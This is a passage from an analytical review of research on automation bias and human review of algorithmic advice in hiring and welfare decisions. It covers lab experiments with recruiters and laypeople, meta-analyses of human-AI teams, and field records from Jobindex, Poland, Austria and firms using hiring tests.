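Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands using a task closer to a personnel decision. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

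In the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias, but they tested only whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert. If people give up their own judgment equally often for both, the test would find no difference, even though a rejected applicant would be just as badly off. The result counts against the idea that computers have special authority, but it does not show that people check a computer's advice.

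The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no extra deference to the algorithm, but they did not show selective adherence, so the evidence for it in these experiments comes from only one of two samples. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants may have been unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. The effect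 may also be weaker among professionals, or the earlier result may have been partly due to chance.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system for predicting crime. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Following advice that one already agrees with is not deference, since the officer would probably have done the same thing without it. When the advice and the intuition differ, officers who follow their intuition can correct a faulty system, but they can also override a fair one. Similarly, a biased manager can override unbiased software that an employer bought to restrain that bias.

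### People and AI against the better of the two

Whether a person improves on a machine depends heavily on how well each performs alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore pools 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a hiring manager does.

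They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, as in most screening decisions. When the task was to create content, such as text or images, people with AI did better by 0.19, but this gain could be due to chance.

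Relative skill mattered more. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier experiment, in which the software was equally accurate:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
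| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people would have scored 73% if they had accepted every output. They scored 69% because their overrides introduced more errors than they removed, so too much deference cannot explain the loss. The same reasoning applies to the other decision tasks in which the AI alone did better than people using it. People in these tasks may also have missed many of the AI's mistakes, but they did worse than the AI because they changed correct answers.

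The bird task is more encouraging for human review. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. An employer rarely knows whether this is true of its recruiters. The average is also a poor guide to any one workplace, since results varied greatly between experiments.

### Language models

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, such as classifiers that output a label. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers:

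| | Mostly older AI (2024) | Generative AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The loss looks bigger for generative AI, but the confidence intervals overlap, and only 171 of the newer results included a test of the AI alone. People did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. They also improved more on their performance alone when the AI's output included an explanation, whereas in 2024 explanations had made no significant difference. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

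Trials with doctors fit the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three in which researchers randomly assigned doctors to work with or without a language model. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither later trial showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

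Another experiment with physicians shows more directly what happens when the model is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) uses Schemmer and colleagues' two measures to compare 736 answers that physicians gave unaided with their answers after seeing a language model's. When the physician was wrong at first and the model was right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time, giving it up in about a third of cases. The 64.6% is a rough estimate, with a confidence interval from 51% to 78%.

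The model also cited sources, and physicians judged whether each one supported its answer. When they found support, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time and resisted wrong advice 35% of the time. When they found none, the figures were 34% and 92%. Part of this gap may arise because physicians who already find an answer convincing read its source more generously. Skitka attributed wrong decisions in the flight simulator to people not looking at the contradicting evidence, whereas these physicians looked at evidence that the model had selected. A recruiter could be misled in the same way by an AI-written rejection note that quotes accurately from the applicant's CV but leaves out the line that would have changed the decision.

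The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that automation bias persists with newer tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Language models have probably changed how accurate the advice is more than how people handle it. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so on questions with a right answer, a doctor or recruiter who overrides a current model is more likely to be replacing a correct answer than the participants in these trials were.

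### Checkable answers and judgments of suitability

Some HR questions have answers that can be checked, as the flight task and the medical cases did. A manager who receives an alert that a driver left the route is in much the same position as the pilots who received the false engine fire warning. Other records can settle the matter, but the manager may suspend the driver without opening them. The error rates from the simulator won't apply to that manager, who doesn't have to steer at the same time and may have a whole afternoon to decide, but the same kinds of error will probably occur.

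Judging whether someone suits a job is more like the MBA forecasts, where even the model, the better forecaster, was poor. In the incentivised rounds of the first study, its predictions missed a student's true rank by 22 percentile points on average, and the participants' missed by 27. The model's correlation of 0.53 means that it accounted for only about 28% of the variation between students. A reviewer would be right to suspect that such a model was often badly wrong, but would usually do worse by replacing its forecast with their own.

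Whether an MBA forecast was right depended on the definition of success. The measure gave equal weight to grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer, and promotions and raises two years later. With different weights, some of the wrong forecasts would have been right. The data also left out applicants the school had rejected, just as hiring data leave out rejected candidates.

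A recruiter who doubts a "fit" score can check it only against their own impression of the applicant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment suggests that people may be less likely to question a low score when it belongs to someone from a group they already expect to do badly.

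## Experiments with recruiters and job applications

How often people follow software's advice varies widely across experiments with job applications. In one, members of the public sided with a racially biased AI about nine times in ten. In another, HR and banking professionals chose the applicant with the much better AI rating only slightly more than half the time. The tasks differed, and in some, following the advice was not obviously a mistake.

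### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

Wilson and colleagues, led from the University of Washington, tested whether people screening résumés would correct an AI that favoured one race. They recruited 575 US residents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of 528. The participants were not professional recruiters; the largest group (39.2%) reported a small amount of experience in hiring and managing people. Everyone earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, regardless of how well they chose.

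The experiment covered eight high-status occupations, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, which paid roughly $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and eight low-status ones, such as housekeeper and usher, which paid $30,000 to $35,000. ChatGPT wrote eight work histories for each occupation, a separate group of 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. They then gave the candidates, all men, names and memberships that signalled race, such as a post in a Black Student Union. The work histories were well matched for most occupations, but those for home health aides differed noticeably in quality.

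In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth had a work history from a different occupation and was plainly unqualified. Participants chose this candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds, which suggests that some were not reading closely. The researchers discarded those rounds. In the remaining rounds, participants had picked three of the four qualified candidates, so the result depended only on whether the one left out was White.

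The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how biased it was. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), real hiring data are almost impossible to get. Each participant did the first round without recommendations and three more in random order:

- Neutral advice recommended one White candidate and one non-White candidate.
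- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.
- Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models did when the researchers had them rank résumés. Some participants saw the mirror image, which favoured non-White candidates equally often.

The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates. For participants, this means leaving out a non-White one.

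| Advice | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

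Without AI, participants showed little racial preference, and their choices did not differ significantly from those they made with neutral advice. When the AI was severely biased, they sided with it about 90% of the time for high-status jobs and about 85% of the time for low-status ones. Their choices were slightly but significantly less lopsided than its advice. When the AI was moderately biased, the rate at which participants favoured White candidates did not differ significantly from the AI's.

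The moderate result is probably more relevant to employers than the severe one. Few would knowingly buy a tool that never recommends Black candidates for well-paid jobs, but an employer could easily buy one with the biases of an ordinary language model. In this experiment, human review removed almost none of that bias. (The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more or less biased.)

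However, no individual choice in the experiment was clearly wrong, so a catch rate would be meaningless. Participants had to leave out one of four candidates who were about equally good, and the AI had recommended two of them. Using the recommendation to break the tie was not unreasonable, and it made little or no difference to the quality of the candidates chosen. The harm lies in the pattern across choices, in which the non-White candidates lost nine ties out of ten. Each participant saw severely biased advice only once and had little chance to notice the bias. The experiment also does not show whether the same people would have followed the AI to a clearly worse candidate.

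### The association test and people's opinions of the advice

Participants also took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. In half of the conditions, participants took the test before choosing candidates, and in the other half they took it afterwards.

Participants who took the test first made less stereotypical choices. For high-status jobs, their preference was 13.0% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. The change for Asian candidates appeared in low-status jobs, where preference for them was 12.6% lower. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern concerned which jobs people chose candidates for, not how closely they followed the AI, so the test may have made people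 think about stereotypes without making them more suspicious of the recommendations.

Neither people's scores on the test nor their experience of hiring helped to predict their choices. The finding about experience gives some reason to doubt that professionals would have been immune, although few of the participants can have had the experience of a full-time recruiter.

After the task, participants rated the quality of the AI's advice and how important it had been to them. Even those who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without AI.

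Participants who said the advice had not been important to them changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to resist a bias they recognise. That would be worrying for an employer whose software has an unusual bias, such as marking down people from one region. But the analysis was exploratory, and people who report ignoring advice may be wrong about what influenced them.

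### Better software and less checking

The Washington team varied how biased the advice was. Economists worry instead that reviewers stop checking when advice is usually right. Dell'Acqua sets out this idea in a short model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, then tests it on recruiters.

In the model, a candidate is either good or not, and *g* is the share who are good. The software gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Among good candidates, the frequency of a score is proportional to *s*ᵃ⁻¹, and among the others to (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹. The number *a* is the software's precision. If *a* is 1, both groups get the same spread of scores and the software is useless. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and the others' near 0. A recruiter who sees the score can then work out how likely the candidate is to be good:

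P(good | *s*) = *g* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / [*g* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *g*)(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹].

The recruiter can decide on the score alone or read the file. Reading always reveals the truth but takes effort worth *k*, where a correct decision is worth 1. Reading is therefore worthwhile only when the probability lies between *k* and 1 − *k*. More precise software pushes the probability towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter reads fewer files.

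Suppose half the candidates are good and *k* is 0.1, so the recruiter reads a file unless the score makes them at least 90% sure. The model then gives these results:

| Precision (*a*) | Software's accuracy alone | Files the recruiter reads | Final errors per 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 16 |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 7 |

Improving the software from 75% to 87.5% accuracy makes the final decisions worse, because the recruiter reads about half as many files. Further improvement makes the decisions better again. The recruiter acts reasonably throughout, because the effort saved matters more to them than the six extra mistakes, but the employer and the rejected applicants may weigh these differently.

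The zero in the first row depends on the assumption that reading a file reveals the truth. In the MBA forecasting studies, people who had the whole file predicted much less accurately than a statistical model. Dell'Acqua accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and argues that the dip would remain if reading only helped recruiters judge candidates, though the best software would then be better than none. Algorithm aversion also improves decisions in the model because of this assumption. Recruiters who underrate the software read more files, and reading a file never leads to a mistake.

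For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. He paid their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data on real people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants were good enough at maths.

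One group of recruiters had no AI. The others had a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and they practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted. The figures below are Dell'Acqua's estimated effects added to the averages for the group without AI, and they exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

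| AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Bad (75% accurate) | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Good (85% accurate) | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, but the evidence is thin. The share of correct decisions differed by about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also counts how confident recruiters were in each decision, those with the worse AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06).

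The differences in behaviour are much clearer. Recruiters followed the better AI more often, and those with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application. Recruiters worked hardest with the bad AI, although the model predicts that people work hardest with no AI. Perhaps an unreliable second opinion led them to question its recommendations. They opened hardly any more sections of the application, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

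The recruiters with the good AI also overrode it too often. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. Their overrides added many more errors than they removed, while overrides by recruiters with the bad AI added roughly as many as they removed. Even the recruiters with the perfect AI, who were told it was more than 99% accurate, rejected about 15% of its recommendations and were wrong every time.

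More experienced recruiters seem to have relied less on the AI. The perfect AI raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with 17 for less experienced recruiters. With the bad AI, the more experienced gained about three points and the less experienced almost nothing, but both estimates are imprecise.

The experiment supports one part of the theory, that people check advice less when they believe it is better. It does not show that employers should buy worse software. Unlike most recruiters, the participants knew the software's error rate and had practised with feedback. A recruiter who believes a vendor's exaggerated accuracy claims might check as little as the good-AI group did, even if the software is as poor as the bad-AI group's.

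### Wrong advice from an algorithm or a person

Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment got both right and wrong advice. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (*Frontiers in Psychology*, 2022), Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux isolated the effect of a single wrong recommendation and varied its source.

The participants were 694 French professionals who screen applications as part of their job. About half had at least three years' experience. They read an advertisement for an HR manager and two short résumés, one suited to the job and one less suitable. A control group got no advice. The rest saw a recommendation for one of the candidates, either from the head of a recruitment agency or from an algorithm made by a fictional start-up. Participants then scored both candidates out of ten and ranked them.

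| Advice | Ranked the less suitable candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Wrong advice from a human expert | 40.0% |
| Wrong advice from an algorithm | 55.4% |

More than a third of the control group chose the less suitable candidate without advice. The 55.4% figure therefore overstates deference to the algorithm, and the difference of about 20 percentage points is a fairer estimate of its effect. If wrong advice never led anyone to the right choice, it caused about three in ten of the recruiters who would have chosen correctly to choose wrongly. Physicians abandoned a similar share of their correct answers when a language model contradicted them.

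The scores followed the same pattern. The control group rated the suitable candidate about half a point higher than the less suitable one. After wrong algorithmic advice, recruiters instead rated the less suitable candidate about 0.2 points higher. Neither wrong human advice nor correct advice from either source changed the scores significantly.

Yet the recruiters reported trusting the human expert more, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. What they said about the advice did not match its effect on them, which was also true of the participants who called the Washington team's recommendations poor.

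Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux call the behaviour typical of automation bias but are cautious about its cause. Recruiters may have thought the algorithm had found something in the résumé that they had missed. Only 5% of them used such tools regularly and 63.1% had never used one, so many had little idea what an algorithm could detect. Recruiters with more expertise were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong recommendation, though that result was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

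The difference between the algorithm and the human expert conflicts with Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch experiments, in which people followed both about equally. The French participants may have been more impressed by a matching algorithm than the Dutch participants were by a prediction about a teacher. The advice was also presented differently. The human expert's advice came as excerpts from phone calls, while the algorithm ranked candidates by how well they matched the job. A precise-looking match rate may be more persuasive than an opinion, whether it comes from a person or an algorithm.

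### Fair and discriminatory software

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether people follow software or mostly ignore it. Fair software should make people's decisions fairer if they follow it, but if they mostly ignore it, fair software will achieve little and discriminatory software will do less harm. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment and the interviews that followed.

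The applicants were real people. The researchers had 528 members of the public add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality. In hiring, the generic model was more accurate, at 91.3% against 84.5%, though the researchers had no separate data to confirm this.

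Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with no AI, a fair AI or a generic AI. Those with AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade, and the researchers told them whether relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. HR professionals earned money for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, and bankers earned the amount that one of theirs had repaid.

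The professionals followed both versions of the AI equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always accepting the AI's choice, and on average those with AI earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion. The EU Policy Lab (2025), presenting the results to a wider audience, wrote that overseers were "just as likely" to follow AI whether or not it was fair. That is correct, but readers could easily take it to mean that the overseers followed the AI closely.

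Even this weak influence affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and led professionals who used it to discriminate against women and Italians. Reviewers can therefore override an AI much of the time and still pass on some of its bias, because the recommendations they override may not be the biased ones.

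The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices; those who had said they preferred men, for example, chose men more often. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their preferences and followed the generic one more when its recommendations matched them. But in their measurements, personal preferences had about the same influence with either AI as with none. That looks more like people making up their own minds and giving the AI a little weight than like selective adherence.

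Paying people for results did not give them a reason to resist discrimination, and may have given them a reason to go along with it, since the discriminatory model was also the more accurate one. In interviews, 13 of the participants described a similar pressure in their real jobs. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests first when those conflicted with fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

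*From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) reports a more recent experiment by researchers at Macquarie Business School in Australia, in which 238 HR professionals chose between candidates with and without disabilities. In complex decisions, they chose disabled candidates 34% of the time, against a neutral benchmark of 50%. An AI that prompted them to focus on job-relevant skills and fairness raised that share significantly compared with a standard AI, and in some cases nearly doubled it. This effect is much larger than that of the fair AI in the European experiment. One difference is that the Australian AI steered people towards fairer choices, while the European one only ignored gender and nationality.

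In some scenarios the professionals chose disabled candidates more than 50% of the time. If the prompts had only helped people judge skills more accurately, the rate should have been near 50% for equally qualified candidates. The higher rate suggests that some participants were giving the answer they thought the AI was steering them towards. Deference can make outcomes fairer when the advice is sound, but it makes the employer dependent on whoever designed the prompts.

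### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in almost every respect that might affect deference.

| Experiment | Participants | Pay for good decisions | Problem with the advice | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Members of the public | No | Favoured one race | About equally qualified |
| Dell'Acqua | Freelance recruiters | Yes | Wrong in 15% or 25% of cases | Above or below a maths threshold |
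| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | Professionals who screen applications | None reported | Recommended the weaker candidate | One more suitable than the other |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Yes | Favoured men and Germans | Varied in several ways |

The experiments are easier to compare by how many choices the advice changed than by how often people agreed with it. In the Washington experiment, about half the participants would have favoured White candidates for high-status jobs without any advice. Severe bias in either direction therefore changed about 40 choices in 100, although people agreed with the AI in 90. For low-status jobs, it changed between 28 and 43, depending on which race the AI favoured. In the French experiment, wrong algorithmic advice changed about 20 choices in 100. In the European one, a two-step advantage in the AI's grade changed perhaps five.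 This estimate is rough because applicants with better grades might have been chosen slightly more than half the time anyway. Dell'Acqua's figures don't allow the same calculation because they don't show how often recruiters without AI would have agreed with it by chance.

Expertise does not clearly explain the differences between these results. The members of the public changed their choices most, but the French and European participants were all professionals, and their results are far apart. Expertise did not clearly protect anyone in the French sample, and hiring experience made no significant difference in the Washington sample.

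A better explanation is how much the candidates differed. When four candidates are about equally good, a recommendation may be the only reason to prefer one, and following it seems to have no downside. When applicants differ in age, education, income and interview score, reviewers have plenty of their own reasons to prefer one. The French résumés fall in between. If this is right, reviewers will defer most on the middling applications in a large pile, where many candidates look alike and a small bias in the software can determine who gets an interview.

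Pay may also affect how much people defer to software. In Dell'Acqua's and the European experiments, participants earned more for better decisions, and they followed advice less than was in their interest. This fits the idea that people defer partly to save effort and stop when mistakes cost them money. But these participants also knew more about the software's faults. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew its error rate, and the European professionals knew whether it might discriminate, while the Washington team told participants only that it was studying whether AI resembled human judgment and saved time. None of these experiments varied pay or warnings on their own, so their effects cannot be separated.

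In these experiments, having a human reviewer was not enough to remove an AI's bias or errors, but the reasons differed. People in the Washington experiment added too little judgment of their own, while those in Dell'Acqua's and the European ones added a good deal, much of it wrong. An employer who responded to the Washington result by urging recruiters to override the AI more often could therefore get more of the wrong judgments seen in the other experiments.

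### What the 90% figure covers

Some sources have misreported the Washington result. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, attributes the 90% figure to recruiters, but the participants were members of the public. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) attributes it to moderately biased AI, for which the rate was between 70% and 77%. The University of Washington correctly reported the 90% figure as the result for severe bias.

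Part of the confusion comes from the study's abstract, which says that people favoured the AI's preferred group "up to 90% of the time" without mentioning how biased the AI had to be to produce that result. Participants sided with the AI about 90% of the time when it recommended candidates of only one race. They were laypeople with no money at stake, and they had four minutes to choose among equally qualified men for a well-paid job.

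The figure could be lower for working recruiters who know the job well, distrust the tool or have to justify their choices to a hiring manager. It could be higher for those who have less than four minutes and hundreds of similar applications. Recruiters may also have an option that none of the participants had. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how recruiters at the recruitment company Jobindex can ignore the AI's list and search for candidates themselves.

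## What the records of systems in use show

Jobindex's recruiters skipped the AI's list of candidates on 21,695 (37%) of the 58,765 jobs they handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Records like these show what professionals do when filling real vacancies, and some cover hundreds of thousands of applicants. But nobody planted known mistakes for the reviewers to find, so researchers have to judge overrides indirectly, for example by the balance between men and women or by how long new hires stay.

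### Gender balance at a Danish recruitment agency

Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, an algorithm has first recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter can pick from these and then search for more, or go straight to searching. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Toine Bogers compared how these ways of working affected women's chances.

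Kaya and Bogers divided the share of women's CVs selected by the share of men's. A result of 1 means the shares were equal, and 0.8 means a woman in the database was 80% as likely as a man to be selected. Where candidates had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from first names.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm alone | 0.70 |
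| Recruiters who skipped its list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at its list (all contacts) | 0.85 |
| Contacts they picked from the list | 0.79 |
| Contacts they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The first row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the algorithm's top picks for each job, choosing as many people as the recruiter actually contacted.

Recruiters' review reduced the skew. On the jobs where they looked at the recommendations, the algorithm's top picks scored 0.71, while the people they chose from the list scored 0.79. Their choices closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity, whereas participants in the Washington experiment reproduced almost all of a moderate bias. Jobindex's recruiters were professionals who could reject the whole list, and their search results hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the algorithm learned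 its skew from a time when recruiters could still see those details. If so, recruiters may have corrected some of it just by judging candidates without that information.

Women's chances also rose with each step that required more of the recruiter's attention. On the same jobs, the ratio was 0.73 for candidates who appeared on the recruiter's screen, 0.78 for those the recruiter clicked on, and 0.85 for those the recruiter contacted. The ratios also varied from month to month. Kaya and Bogers think workload is a plausible reason, because Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods.

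They also conclude that people and AI together produce fairer lists than people alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the AI, often according to how difficult a job looked or which industry it was in. The two sets of jobs do seem to have differed. The algorithm's top picks scored 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters checked its list and 0.70 on all jobs, which implies about 0.68 on the jobs where they skipped it. Since no recruiter had influenced those picks, the jobs themselves may account for much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. (The paper's text gives this difference as 0.063, but its own averages are only 0.041 apart.)

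The mix of vacancies may also explain part of the gap between men and women. If Jobindex has more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, even a fair recruiter will contact men more often. Kaya and Bogers partly controlled for this by comparing candidates within each of 87 job categories, and men still had better chances in about 85% of them.

Jobindex can see whether candidates reply, but not whom the employers hired. Lists with a higher ratio drew very slightly more positive replies, so recruiters don't seem to have achieved a better balance by contacting women who weren't interested in the job.

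### Job seekers' categories in Poland and Austria

Staff in Polish job centres had much less freedom to depart from an algorithm's result than Jobindex recruiters, who can skip the algorithm's list if they dislike it. From 2014 to 2019, the Polish staff used a computer-based tool to measure how employable each unemployed person was, as Sztandar-Sztanderska describes in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). The score sorted people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, 2% of unemployed people had the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and people in rural areas were more likely to get the third profile, which reduced their chances of receiving help.

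Clerks could change a profile, but HIIG notes that the rules made this difficult. Even a very low override rate would therefore be poor evidence of automation bias, because a clerk who thought a profile was wrong may have left it alone to avoid the trouble. Clerks might also have influenced the profile earlier, without overriding the computer, by choosing a different one of the 22 set answers to a question about the main obstacle to returning to work.

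In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

Unemployed people had little chance of correcting a mistake themselves. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, called for such a right after collecting statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewing officials and unemployed people. Counsellors also became more suspicious of people who asked how the system had reached its result, according to earlier research cited in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020).

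Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the scheme to the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The court overturned the system, but not because of how well or badly clerks had reviewed the profiles.

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, designed a similar system but promised its advisers more control. The software puts people in group A if it gives them more than a 66% chance of working for at least three months in the next seven. It puts them in group C if it gives them less than a 25% chance of working for at least six months in the next two years. Everyone else is in group B, where the AMS planned to concentrate its spending. Allhutter and colleagues analysed documents from before and during the test phase, which began in November 2018. These documents show what the AMS expected of its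 advisers, but not how often advisers overruled the software.

Formally, advisers usually made the final decision. AMS (2020) told them this in training slides but listed exceptions for cases where an AMS rule fixed the person's group, as for young people, or where a further check, the *Perspektivencheck*, contradicted the adviser. In an AMS script for conversations with clients, the adviser explains that their own assessment always counts for more than the computer's result. The adviser could add a second classification but could not change the computer's calculation.

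Disagreeing with the software also took more work. The AMS expected advisers to explain to clients why they had overruled a classification, in meetings that Allhutter and colleagues describe as already comparatively short. Advisers who were short of time would have had good reason to accept a classification they doubted.

But more overrides would not necessarily have helped job seekers. Defenders of the system said that advisers rated people's chances lower than the software did. If so, an override could move someone from group A to group B, which would bring more support, or from B to C, which would take it away.

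AMS (2019) asserted that the software combined with advisers' corrections would "certainly" give the best results. In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, which gives reason to doubt this. The AMS could have tested its claim by recording each correction and checking later whether the adviser or the software had predicted better.

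### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, came closer to finding out whether overrides were right. They used records from 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry, call-centre work or marking standardised tests. The firms had adopted an online test with questions about technical skills, personality, reasoning and situations at work. An algorithm used the answers to rate 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colours but let them hire the people they preferred. The records from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

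The main outcome was how long hires stayed. Half of those whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days, although the firms had paid for up to several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%, so it contained useful information. Still, the differences between colours were modest among the people managers hired. Of those whose jobs had ended, greens stayed an average of 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. So a manager with some insight into applicants might reasonably have hoped to improve on the test.

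Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. Managers with few green applicants have fewer chances to make exceptions, so the researchers divided the count by the largest number possible:

exception rate = [*Y*ₕ × *G*ₙ + *R*ₕ × (*G*ₙ + *Y*ₙ)] / maximum possible exceptions.

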